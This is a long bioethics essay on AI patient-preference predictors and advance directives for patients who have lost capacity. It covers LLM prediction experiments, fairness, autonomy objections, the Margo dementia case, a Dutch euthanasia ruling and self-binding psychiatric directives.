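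Real people who disagreed with each other were much harder for language models to predict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers gave eight language models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict the other 20 as if they were that person. For comparison, they fitted two simple models to the same 20 choices, a small neural network and a decision tree, which sorts cases by a short series of tests such as whether a patient is over a certain age.

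| Predictor | Accuracy without the person's choices | Accuracy with 20 of their choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by more than two points, and some of the others got worse. The simple models' results show that the 20 choices contained enough information to predict what a person would say next, so the language models failed to use it. General knowledge may explain why GPT-4 had done so much better with the synthetic kidney patients. Almost everyone prefers a kidney that lasts, but people disagree about how much a patient's drinking or dependants should count.

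These language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may learn more from examples. The task also suited the simple models, because every case came as the same short list of attributes, and a decision tree cannot read free text such as a letter. Choosing between two strangers also differs from choosing one's own treatment.

Still, the result suggests fitting a simple model to a person's answers when they have a fixed format, and using the language model for letters and conversations. It also sets a higher standard for new systems than relatives' predictions do. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) criticises a race towards ever more complex models, based on the assumption that more data and more refined methods will bring predictions closer to what patients want. In the kidney experiment, the models with by far the most training data did worst.

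### Checking an answer that nobody can confirm

All of these tests compare a prediction with an answer that someone gave or a simulation produced. For a patient who has lost capacity, there may be no such answer. Earp and colleagues explain that the patient may have left no record and cannot say now what they would have wanted. The patient may die without ever being able to answer. If they recover, the illness may have changed their outlook, and so their answer.

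A relative's prediction cannot be checked either, so Earp and colleagues propose testing the predictor in the same experiments as relatives and comparing the results. Where possible, researchers would also study people who are close to losing capacity. They would make predictions from older data and compare them with what these people say shortly before losing capacity and, in some cases, after recovering. This would be better evidence than healthy people's answers about CPR. But patients who recover may have different wishes from those who do not, and the predictor would matter most for patients who do not recover.

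People who volunteer for such research may not be typical either. A PPP is meant for patients who left no clear wishes, often because they preferred not to talk about dying. Rid and Wendler point out that such people may also refuse to answer the survey, which would leave the predictor with little data on the patients who most need it.

Researchers could also test whether using a predictor improves care. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) notes a suggestion to measure whether patients get care that matches their goals and whether those who decide regret their decisions less. The first measure has the same problem, since someone has to know the patient's goals. The second could mislead, because a daughter may feel less regret when a computer agreed with her, even if they were both wrong.

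People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose a woman has a settled view about a treatment but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, because she misread the question or was having a bad day. If researchers ask her twice, her two answers will match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A predictor that always gave her settled view would score 90 per cent, because her stray answers would count as its errors. A score of 80 per cent may therefore be closer to the maximum than it seems. Earp and colleagues cite a language model, built from interviews, whose accuracy approached the consistency of people's own answers two weeks apart. It predicted general attitudes and values, and nobody yet knows whether the method would work as well for treatment choices.

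A doctor also needs to know which predictions to trust. In the study of synthetic kidney patients, GPT-4's average confidence was between about 76 and 79 out of 100, close to its actual accuracy. This is encouraging, but a system could achieve the same average by reporting 79 for every patient, which would not help the doctor distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones. Dickerson and colleagues found that language models seldom expressed indecision, choosing to toss a coin between two patients much less often than people did when given that option.

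### Whose wishes are harder to predict?

A good average can hide poor results for some patients. Suppose a predictor is right 75 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of patients and 50 per cent of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 72.5 per cent, which beats the usual figure for relatives. But for the remaining tenth it does no better than chance, and their relatives would probably have done better.

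Medical records make this kind of gap likely. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that the records often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which the paper attributes to both historical mistrust and cultural differences. A missing order may mean that the patient wanted CPR, or that they never discussed it with a doctor they could trust. If a model learns from the records that a missing order means the patient wanted CPR, it will treat patients who never had that discussion as if they had chosen CPR.

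The paper predicts that models based on a patient's own data will do much better. That seems plausible for someone with a long and detailed record, but a P4 would have little data on a person who rarely wrote anything down or whose doctors never recorded what the person said. Language and culture matter too. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a version for China would need training adapted to Chinese medicine.

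Leaving ethnicity out of a PPP might not solve the problem. Rid and Wendler cite studies in which race was associated with treatment preferences, so including it may raise average accuracy. But the model would then predict one Black patient's wishes from what other Black patients tend to want. Some of the experienced proxies interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* worried about bias against minority groups. Testing for this bias would mean reporting the PPP's accuracy separately for each group and comparing it with how accurately relatives in that group predict patients' choices.

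Some patients want something unusual for their group. Relatives often fail to identify them, and a predictor that learns mainly from other people is likely to miss them too. If a man once told his sister that he would refuse ventilation, her memory of that conversation is better evidence of his wishes than the fact that people in his group nearly always accept it.

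## Is an accurate prediction enough to speak for someone?

What a man told his sister about the treatment he would want matters most when it conflicts with what people like him usually choose. If the two agree, a hospital could have chosen the same treatment from statistics alone. Some philosophers think a hospital that did so would still have failed to respect him, however accurate the statistics were.

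*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper about using preference predictors for children, divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. A predictor can help only with the factual question. Critics who appeal to autonomy dispute the moral claim, at least when the prediction is based on correlations instead of the patient's own reasons.

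### Two predictors, one answer

Suppose an 81-year-old woman is unconscious after a stroke, and her doctors want to know whether she would accept a feeding tube. One predictor uses her age and postcode, and another uses forty years of her letters. Both predict that she would refuse, and both were right 80 per cent of the time in tests. If all that matters is which treatment she receives, the two predictors are equally good.

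Her postcode can help predict her choice without having caused it. People in her area may be more reluctant than others to burden their families, and that reluctance is harder to measure than where they live. The complaint that the postcode predictor treats her as if her address had made the choice for her is therefore a misunderstanding.

A better complaint is that a prediction may rest on reasons she would not accept. If she had thought hard about her religion but never about her age, a prediction based on her religion would fit her understanding of herself, while one based on her age would not, even if both were correct. In their original proposal for the P4, Earp and colleagues discuss requiring a predictor to use only information that the person would see as properly connected to their preferences, or at least would not reject. This requirement would probably allow the use of her letters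 but not her postcode.

Defenders of the PPP reply that this objection confuses reasons with evidence. The predictor uses a patient's postcode as evidence of whether she would want a feeding tube, not as a reason to refuse one, and what happens to her depends on the treatment she gets, however it was chosen. They imagine a patient who disliked her birthplace and wanted nobody to consider it. The predictor has a 75 per cent chance of matching her treatment wishes if it uses her birthplace, and a 55 per cent chance if it doesn't. On their view, using it promotes her autonomy, although it goes against what she wanted from her proxy. They also imagine a game show in which a couple win a million dollars if one correctly guesses the other's treatment choices. Most contestants would want their partner to use whatever method worked best.

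The game show is a limited comparison because a million dollars is worth the same however one wins it, while people disagree about whether it matters how a decision made for someone else is reached. Still, few people would accept a much higher risk of unwanted treatment just to stop a predictor from using their birthplace. In the largest survey on the subject, nearly 80 per cent of patients wanted a predictor used if it made their families' predictions more accurate. Fifteen per cent did not want one used at all, and a hospital that knows a patient holds this view has a good reason not to use one.

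The two predictors also differ in whom they get wrong. Suppose 100 women share the patient's age and postcode, and 80 of them would refuse the tube. The postcode predictor returns "refuse" for all 100, so it is wrong about all 20 who would accept. If the letters predictor is right about 80 per cent of the women in each group, it also makes 20 mistakes, but it is right about 16 of the 20 who would accept. This is a reason to prefer the letters even when overall accuracy is equal, and it does not depend on a particular theory of autonomy.

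Some critics want a predictor to understand the person's reasons too. In their 2026 review of the objections, Earp and colleagues answer that it is useful to know that Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. That is true while the person's situation matches the one they had in mind. When it does not, as with a man who refused ventilators and then had an allergic reaction, the person's reason is the best guide to what they would want.

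### Is a prediction the same as a choice?

*Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) compares predictors to a well-known legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99 per cent of the blue buses in her city, but a somewhat reliable witness says this one belonged to another firm. Given the statistics, it still seems more likely than not that the Blue Bus Company was responsible, which is the usual standard in a civil case. But most American courts would not find against the company without evidence about this particular bus.

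Sharadin then imagines a hospital that ignores a patient's advance directive. The patient refused palliative care in writing, but 99.94 per cent of similar people want it, so the doctors provide it. Nobody has proposed using a predictor in this way. The patient seems to have a serious complaint, but it is hard to say what the complaint is. People can be mistaken about their own preferences, so if the statistics are reliable enough, ignoring the directive makes the patient more likely to get what they want. Sharadin concludes only that anyone who objects to bare statistics in court should also worry about them in hospital.

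Defenders reply that a patient preference predictor would draw on many characteristics, and that in most proposals the family's evidence could still outweigh its prediction. They also argue that a court needs strong evidence to overturn a presumption that the defendant is not liable, whereas predictors are for cases where neither treatment option is the default. The second argument depends on local law. In Nancy Cruzan's case, Missouri's default was to continue treatment, and a prediction from her age and postcode could hardly have met the state's standard of proof.

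Funer and Hempeler give a better explanation of why overriding the directive is wrong. They cite the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who argue that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person who writes one is making a decision, not just leaving a clue about what they would decide. A pollster may know almost for certain how someone will vote, but is not entitled to fill in their ballot. On this view, no level of accuracy would let a prediction override a valid directive that covers the situation.

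Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, goes further and denies that a P4 could respect the autonomy of someone who can no longer decide. Annoni thinks predictors might still be worth having because they could honour a patient's identity and ease the burden on relatives. Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, also disputes the claim that more accurate predictions would respect autonomy better.

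Annoni argues that if matching someone's presumed values were enough to respect their autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably approve. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that a competent patient's own decision comes first, and secretly giving a placebo bypasses it. When a patient cannot decide, a directive is the next best guide, followed by the person's known or inferred values. They add that requiring explicit and specific consent would also rule out practices that most people accept, such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

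This answers the placebo example, but it means accepting that an inference carries less authority than a choice. That is no reason to prefer relatives to predictors, because a daughter's guess about what her mother would choose is also an inference. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, makes this point by distinguishing two ideas of autonomy. Neither a predictor nor a relative can supply autonomy if it means making one's own decisions, but either can help if it means living in line with one's own preferences, and then accuracy matters a great deal.

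### Marchegiani's dilemma

The P4 was supposed to avoid part of the autonomy objection by learning from the person's own words. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it cannot do this in any useful way. The argument has four steps:

1. A P4 has two aims. It should predict what the person would choose, and it should base the prediction on that person's own values instead of on population statistics.
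2. The person's records either contain material that bears directly on the decision or they do not.
3. If they do, the family and doctors should read that material. Training a model on it removes the date, the audience and any sign that the person was joking.
4. If they do not, the model fills the gap with patterns it learned from other people's writing. It is then doing the same job as a PPP, but in a form that suggests personal knowledge.

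It is also very hard to tell from the answer which of these has happened. Training spreads the person's text across the model's parameters, and current methods for tracing an answer to its source take a lot of computation or fail when the model paraphrases.

Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, she had told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A P4 might correctly report that she would refuse life support, but what she told her friend shows this more clearly. In another version, her records contain nothing relevant, and the P4 still gives a confident answer. In the most realistic version, Alice spent years in a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people was a sin. She had recently confided doubts to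 a friend, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A model trained on all of this would tend to reproduce the view she had expressed most often.

Earp and colleagues treat the pull towards other people's views as a technical problem. Developers can adjust how strongly training on the personal text changes the model, and only tests will show how well this works. But stronger training cannot help much if the text doesn't cover the question. They also suggest that a P4 could include reasons with its prediction, for example by citing an old email in which the patient reacted to a friend's father's stroke. This would be valuable if the family could open the email. Otherwise, they could not rule out that the model had made it up.

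Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a Patient Preference Retriever, which searches the person's records and quotes them. Software divides the records into short passages, labels each with its date and source, and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A language model turns the doctor's question into two opposing statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its negation. The system finds the passages closest in meaning to each statement and shows them word for word, with links to the originals. The family and doctors then interpret the passages.

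In the sample output for Alice, one column contains an email to her sister about not wanting to live attached to machines, and the other contains a message from an illness scare in which she said she did not want to leave her children alone. Readers can check both and consider what prompted them. But the retriever's sorting is also an interpretation. The sample lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and her remark that faith was a big part of her life as evidence in favour of it. Many registered donors would want every chance of survival, and plenty of religious people refuse treatment. Showing the closest matches on each side could also make the evidence look balanced even if she had said one thing forty times and the other twice.

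Privacy is another concern. A search for Alice's views on life support might reveal an affair to her family, or expose what a friend had told her in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that someone impartial and bound by confidentiality could read the results first. That person would have considerable power over what the family saw, so the search should leave a record that others can inspect.

### Many weak clues

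The dilemma is most convincing when the evidence is either a clear statement or nothing at all. Often a person leaves many small clues, none decisive alone. Suppose the woman with the stroke left ten, including that she turned down a second round of physiotherapy, moved home from hospital early, and wrote admiringly of a neighbour who died without treatment. Suppose also that each clue is 1.5 times as likely if she would refuse the tube as if she would accept it. If the odds start even, one clue raises the probability of refusal only to 60 per cent, but all ten together, if they are independent, raise it to about 98 per cent (1.5¹⁰ is about 58, giving odds of 58 to 1).

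A retriever might miss most of these clues, because a note about physiotherapy does not resemble a statement about feeding tubes. A family might also struggle to combine them. In the kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, the small neural network succeeded by finding a pattern across a person's choices that nobody could have found by looking for a direct statement.

Such a prediction can easily go wrong. If each clue is really only 1.1 times as likely under refusal, the same arithmetic gives a probability of 72 per cent after ten clues, not 98. If all ten come from one miserable month in hospital, they may be little more informative than one, and a system that multiplied them anyway would be very confident without good reason.

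Marchegiani could reply that the link between turning down physiotherapy and refusing a feeding tube comes from other people's behaviour, so the prediction is still statistical. But this is partly true of direct statements too. A reader understands a remark about "being hooked to a machine" by knowing what people usually mean by it. Personal and statistical evidence therefore differ in degree, and the patient's decision to leave hospital early is much stronger evidence of her values than her postcode is. Marchegiani accepts that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an open question, but would want a P4 to be significantly more accurate than a retriever before giving up transparency.

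A system could avoid much of this trade-off by listing each clue, its source and its weight, along with the total. Her son could then point out that she went home early because her dog was ill, and the system could recalculate without that clue. A fine-tuned model's answer would be harder to correct.

### What a human decider adds

Some people think relatives should decide even if a machine predicts better. One argument is that the family has a right to decide for its members, regardless of what they would have wanted. This is hard to accept in full. If a 30-year-old is unconscious after a crash but should recover and live another 50 years, nobody would let the family refuse treatment because of its own preferences. A more modest argument is that many patients want their relatives involved. That is a good reason to involve them, although in research on patients' priorities only 21.8 per cent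 still put family involvement first if their family did not know their wishes.

Deciding for someone also requires judgments that a prediction cannot provide. Suppose a predictor gives a 70 per cent probability that a man would refuse a ventilator. Someone must judge whether that is high enough to stop treatment. If wrongly ending treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, doctors should stop only when the probability of refusal is above 75 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. The man's data might show how he would have compared the mistakes, but if not, someone else has to compare them and defend the result. A proxy can also look for another option, such as trying the ventilator for three days.

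It is unclear what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues say that the P4 should look for the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, which may differ from what the person would have chosen. If a man wanted to get better but had a morbid fear of needles, they think the P4 should not recommend against an intravenous drug. This seems humane, but it makes the prediction harder to check, since experiments compare predictions with the choices people make. Someone must also decide which of the man's fears reflect his deeper values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here because his behaviour alone cannot show whether avoiding needles was a wish or a mistake.

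These are reasons to have someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. A court can question a daughter about how she reached her conclusion, and a doctor can ask her what she would say to her brother, who disagrees. Earp and colleagues, one of whom owns a company that develops preference predictors, agree that relatives and clinicians should remain responsible, with the P4 as an optional source of evidence. They think a surprising prediction could help by prompting relatives to explain their reasoning, which might reveal that money or their own needs had influenced them.

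Keeping a person formally in charge may not stop a prediction from having too much influence. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* considers how to weigh a family's belief that treatment no longer fits their mother's values against a prediction from her data. Courts usually rank substituted judgment above best interests, so clinicians might feel bound by the prediction even if its use was voluntary. An anonymous reviewer of the 2026 paper raised a similar worry about pressure on relatives, and Earp and colleagues propose small, controlled trials to measure it. One simple precaution would be to record the relatives' view and reasons before showing them the prediction.

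### Predictors for best-interests decisions

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest a use for predictors that might avoid the autonomy objection. They accept, for the sake of argument, a very strong version of the claim that predictors rely improperly on impersonal information. They argue that a predictor could still make best-interests decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. Such decisions are common in intensive care, where developers could improve the technology in what the paper calls a "safe harbour" before using it for anything more contentious.

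The proposal makes most sense if best interests means what a reasonable person would want in the patient's condition. Data about other people are then the right kind of evidence, and nobody has to claim that they reveal the individual's wishes. But if the standard meant doing what the patient would prefer, *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* warns that it would become the same as substituted judgment. The autonomy objection would then apply again. In David James's case, Lady Hale interpreted English law as falling between these two standards.

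Most people may choose something that is bad for them, for instance if they want resuscitation because they overestimate how often it works. The majority's choice would also be a poor guide for someone like Joseph Saikewicz, who could not understand why treatment hurt. A predictor for best-interests decisions would need data on how patients fare after treatment, including how much pain and fear they feel, as well as data on what healthy people say they want.

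Predictors may be most useful for patients who have no relatives and left no record of their wishes, but these patients also have nobody to notice when a prediction about them is wrong. Earp and colleagues recognise this fairness problem and call for institutional safeguards, but they would not exclude these patients.

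## What if the person now seems to want something else?

A directive can record someone's wishes correctly and still conflict with how that person behaves once they are ill. Philosophers usually discuss this conflict through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, writes that Margo painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in what looked like random order and did not seem to remember anyone's name. Firlik thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin then imagined that Margo, while capable, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

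### Dworkin's case for letting Margo die

Dworkin thought that doctors should follow the directive. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) argues that we should respect people's choices, even ones that are bad for them, because autonomy protects their capacity to shape a life according to their own values. Dworkin doesn't think it is enough to say that people usually know their own interests best, since smokers who think they would be better off not smoking are still free to smoke. In his view, someone with serious dementia has lost the capacity to shape her life, so her present choices lack the authority that autonomy gives. Her earlier choices keep that authority because they were decisions about how her whole life should go. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

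Dworkin supports this view with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. In one version, the man is dying but of sound mind, and he begs for blood. Dworkin would give it to him, even if he were certain to regret it the next day. In the other version, an accident has deranged the man, he demands blood, and he will be appalled to have received it when he recovers. Dworkin thinks a transfusion would then violate his autonomy. The man's later regret is the same in both versions, so Dworkin concludes that the difference is whether he was still able to change his mind.

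The example shows that future regret is not enough to override a competent person's plea. But because the man recovers in both versions, it does not show that incapacity is enough to override the plea of someone who, like Margo, will not recover and so will never regret being saved.

Dworkin accepted that his view was harsh. It would apply even to a patient who begged to live, though he allowed that there might be other good reasons to do as the patient asked. He also limited it to people who had made an actual decision with their later condition in mind. A guess based on someone's character does not count, so precedent autonomy does not apply to the many people with dementia who never made such a decision.

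His second argument, from *Life's Dominion* (1993), concerns Margo's interests. People have experiential interests in enjoying what they do, and critical interests in living well by their own standards. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but Dworkin held that her critical interests survive and that the directive is her final judgment about them. Dying would then be in her best interests, however much she enjoys her days. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* rejects that inference, finding a flaw in each of three ways of using past desires to show that death would be good for such a patient, including the idea that a life's value depends on its overall shape. The argument from autonomy could still hold, since people may refuse treatment that would be good for them.

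### Dresser and Jaworska on the woman Margo is now

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would probably give Margo the antibiotics. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. She also doubts that healthy people can predict what their lives with dementia will be like. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (Walsh, 2020) similarly argues that dementia changes how people judge their lives and that the resulting preferences are legitimate.

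Some people, however, know quite well what they are refusing. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) points out that relatives of people with dementia have often watched it for years. Other people fear the contentment itself. The paper quotes the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, for whom the most horrifying prospect is happily watching a television programme for toddlers, so telling him that he might enjoy it would not change his mind.

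Dresser's other doubt is about identity. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's theory, a person continues to exist through psychological connections such as memory. If Margo has almost none left, the woman who signed the directive was arguably someone else and had no right to decide for her. But that view would make it hard to explain why Margo still owns her savings or has a daughter. Wijsbek and Nys reply that someone with severe dementia may no longer be the same person in Parfit's sense but is still the same human being, and that human being is the one the directive's writer was worried about.

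The argument from Margo's present enjoyment does not depend on the claim about identity. Its weakness is that it could justify ignoring any wish the patient has forgotten. If present experience is all that matters, a nursing home may serve meat to a lifelong vegetarian who has forgotten her principles and likes the taste. Some people accept this. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a passage that calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. Dworkin thought that a person's dignity could still be at stake when they no longer had any sense of it.

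Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She argues that many can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Carter lists three signs of valuing: the person thinks they are right to care about the thing, their self-respect depends on it, and it matters to them apart from how it feels. Someone who values things has some capacity for autonomy, even if they need help to act on it.

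Firlik's description of Margo doesn't give enough detail to tell whether she values painting or only enjoys it. She may just like the feel of the brush, but if she is ashamed of a careless picture, she probably values painting. Even then, she has expressed no opinion about antibiotics. Someone has to infer that she would want to stay alive to paint, which is plausible but less direct than a signed refusal.

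Carter would overrule the directive when, as here, a painless treatment would save Margo's life. Carter argues that people's values can properly change. At eighteen, Carter was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music, but later dropped the idea, and nobody would hold an adult to that earlier conviction. But Carter gave up music after thinking about it, whereas Margo never reconsidered her directive. Den Hartogh draws the same distinction, arguing that a religious convert has revoked their old values, while someone with dementia has only lost sight of them.

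How far the directive should bind Margo's doctors seems to depend on whether she foresaw that she might be content. Refusing treatment "even if I seem happy" would be a decision about the life she has now. But if she wrote the refusal after watching her mother's misery in a nursing home, she may have been refusing a condition she is not in.

### The Dutch case

Dutch courts have ruled on a real conflict between a directive and a patient's later words, though it concerned euthanasia rather than refusal of treatment. The mother of the patient, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel, had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs Cornel asked in writing for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was "still passably conscious". In 2015 she changed this to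 "when I deem the time is right". By the time she entered a nursing home in March 2016, she could no longer make that judgement.

There she mistook other residents for her pupils and hit staff who intervened. At night she banged on doors, looking for her husband. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when the geriatrician Marinou Arends asked whether she should help her die, Mrs Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. Two independent doctors, the care team and the family agreed that the suffering was unbearable and that the directive's conditions were met. Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. As Arends was injecting a later drug, Mrs Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law laid her back down.

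A review committee and a medical disciplinary court both had concerns, mainly about the wording of the directive (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019, *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*). A criminal court acquitted Arends in 2019. The case then went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law, with no further consequences for her.

The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal and held that a written request can replace a spoken one if it specifically asks for euthanasia in advanced dementia. Doctors may interpret the request using other evidence of what the patient intended, and may give a sedative first if the patient could behave unpredictably. But the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and a doctor must not proceed if the patient's words or behaviour show that their condition differs from the one the request describes.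 Margo could not lawfully receive euthanasia under these rules because she is not suffering, but that does not settle whether doctors should treat her pneumonia. Wijsbek and Nys argue that nobody has a right to be killed, so declining a request for euthanasia does not violate anyone's autonomy, but treating someone against their will always does.

Wijsbek and Nys also think it made no sense to ask Mrs Cornel to confirm her request, because she did not understand what euthanasia was. If so, her daily statements that she wanted to die were not requests for it either. They were still evidence of distress, as her crying was. But a doctor cannot count the remarks that match the directive as wishes and dismiss the others as symptoms.

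Dutch doctors rarely perform euthanasia on the basis of a directive alone. In 2022, six patients with advanced dementia received it on that basis, compared with 282 people with dementia who could still ask for it themselves, according to *No (true) right to die*. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (Coers, Ronde and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 requests by people with directives, through interviews in 2020 with doctors, other staff and relatives. Seven patients received euthanasia, only two of whom had clearly lost capacity. Doctors wanted to see the suffering for themselves. One turned down a request, remarking that the man still danced. His wife described suffering "you wouldn't wish on a dog", including falls, a catheter and nights of shouting.

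The doctor and the wife had seen the same man at different hours, so a record of whole days and nights might have narrowed their disagreement, but it could not have settled how much an afternoon's dancing should count against a night of shouting. Doctors with experience of euthanasia were probably overrepresented in the study, so even its cautious findings may overstate how willing Dutch doctors are to act on a directive. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (de Boer, Coers and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 30 medical, ethical and legal experts agreed that a patient's current behaviour and expressions should override the directive, even after the patient has lost capacity.

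### American options

American laws on medical aid in dying, under which a doctor prescribes lethal drugs to a terminally ill patient, are little use to people who want to avoid advanced dementia, because they usually lose the capacity to ask before they are within six months of death. In November 2026 the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published an essay on other options, *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* (Pope, Wechkin and colleagues, 2026). The first is to stop eating and drinking voluntarily, which the essay describes as legal in every state and relatively peaceful with good palliative care.

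This avoids the conflict between earlier and later wishes, because the person decides while capable and can change their mind. But they may give up months or years they would have enjoyed. Margo, for example, would have had to die before reaching the condition she was in when Firlik met her.

A directive to stop all food and drink at a later stage would avoid that drawback, but carers might then have to refuse food to someone who is hungry. Hope Wechkin, who co-wrote the essay, has proposed minimal comfort feeding, in which carers would give food and drink only as far as the patient needs them for comfort. *Minimal Comfort Feeding for Patients with Advanced Dementia* (2025) explains that current practice is to keep offering food by hand, which can prolong life for years. GeriPal's *Hastening Death by Stopping Eating and Drinking* describes the proposal as a middle way between routine feeding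 and withholding everything. It would do little to carry out the directive of someone like Margo if she kept asking for meals, but it would matter more for a patient who swallows whatever a carer offers and shows no sign of hunger.

### Psychiatric directives that bind the writer

In psychiatry, people sometimes write a directive because they expect to disagree with it later. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that in a manic episode she will feel wonderful, spend her savings and refuse treatment. She can use a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, to instruct doctors to treat her anyway. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that patients draw up these directives with their treatment team and cannot revoke them in the circumstances for which they wrote them.

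She has said in advance that her later refusal will be weak evidence of a change of mind. Suppose she would refuse during mania with probability 0.95 if her settled view had changed, and 0.9 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.06 to 1 in favour of a real change of mind. A refusal for a reason she had not predicted would be stronger evidence. For example, if she says that the drug damaged her kidneys last time, her doctors should check whether it did.

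She is also better placed than Margo was to judge the state she is writing about, because she has probably been through it before and returned to her usual self. After each episode she can say whether the treatment was right and rewrite the directive, a chance that a person with dementia does not get.

In a British survey, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, 463 of 565 respondents with bipolar disorder (82 per cent) endorsed self-binding directives, mostly because illness distorted their thinking. The Netherlands has had legal rules for these directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that completion rates there have stayed very low and that doctors rarely impose treatment on the basis of one. The evidence that people want self-binding directives is therefore much stronger than the evidence that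 they work.

The main difficulty is timing, because the directive is most useful early in an episode, before the damage, when the woman may still have capacity. If she does, her refusal is a competent change of mind, like that of the Jehovah's Witness who was of sound mind. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects to using these contracts for a group of patients who would probably still be competent when they refused. A directive can name specific warning signs for doctors to check, such as three nights without sleep, but they still need to assess her capacity.

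### Asking the person

Before anyone weighs an old document against new behaviour, they should find out whether the person can still decide. Pope (2023), in lecture slides on advance directives, notes that a patient may have capacity in the morning but not in the afternoon, and that some causes of incapacity are reversible. For example, a woman with an infection may need antibiotics, sleep and her hearing aids before anyone can tell what she thinks. If she has capacity, her present decision takes precedence over the old document.

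In supported decision-making, the person still makes the decision, and others help them understand the choice and express a view. The UN committee on disability rights wants this to replace guardianship. A helper might explain one option at a time, use pictures, or take the person to see a care home before asking about it. Asking again on another day, in different words, helps show whether an answer is stable. An AI could explain the choice in words the person has always used and keep an exact record of the questions and answers.

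Asking the person what they want is worthwhile even if they lack capacity. A woman who says "no" to an oxygen mask may dislike the mask, fear the stranger holding it, or want to be left to die. Her carers could rule out the first two by trying different masks and having a familiar nurse hold them. They might then find that her behaviour never conflicted with her directive.

The person's answer can also come from the helper. In the study by Coers and colleagues, a doctor judged that a man who asked for euthanasia was only echoing his partner. Seeing the person alone for part of the conversation is a simple way to check for this. It also helps to write down the questions, because "You don't want to go on like this, do you?" is likely to get a different answer from "How are your days?"

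### Patients who can follow commands but cannot move

Some patients who seem unable to answer can understand what people say to them, a condition doctors call cognitive motor dissociation. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 2006 case in which researchers asked a 23-year-old woman, who had been in a vegetative state for five months, to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. A brain scan showed activity similar to that of healthy volunteers.

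In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) tested whether 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres could follow commands. Staff first tested each patient at the bedside. They then gave commands, such as to imagine opening and closing a hand, while recording brain activity by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), electroencephalography (EEG) or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) followed commands in at least one of the recordings.

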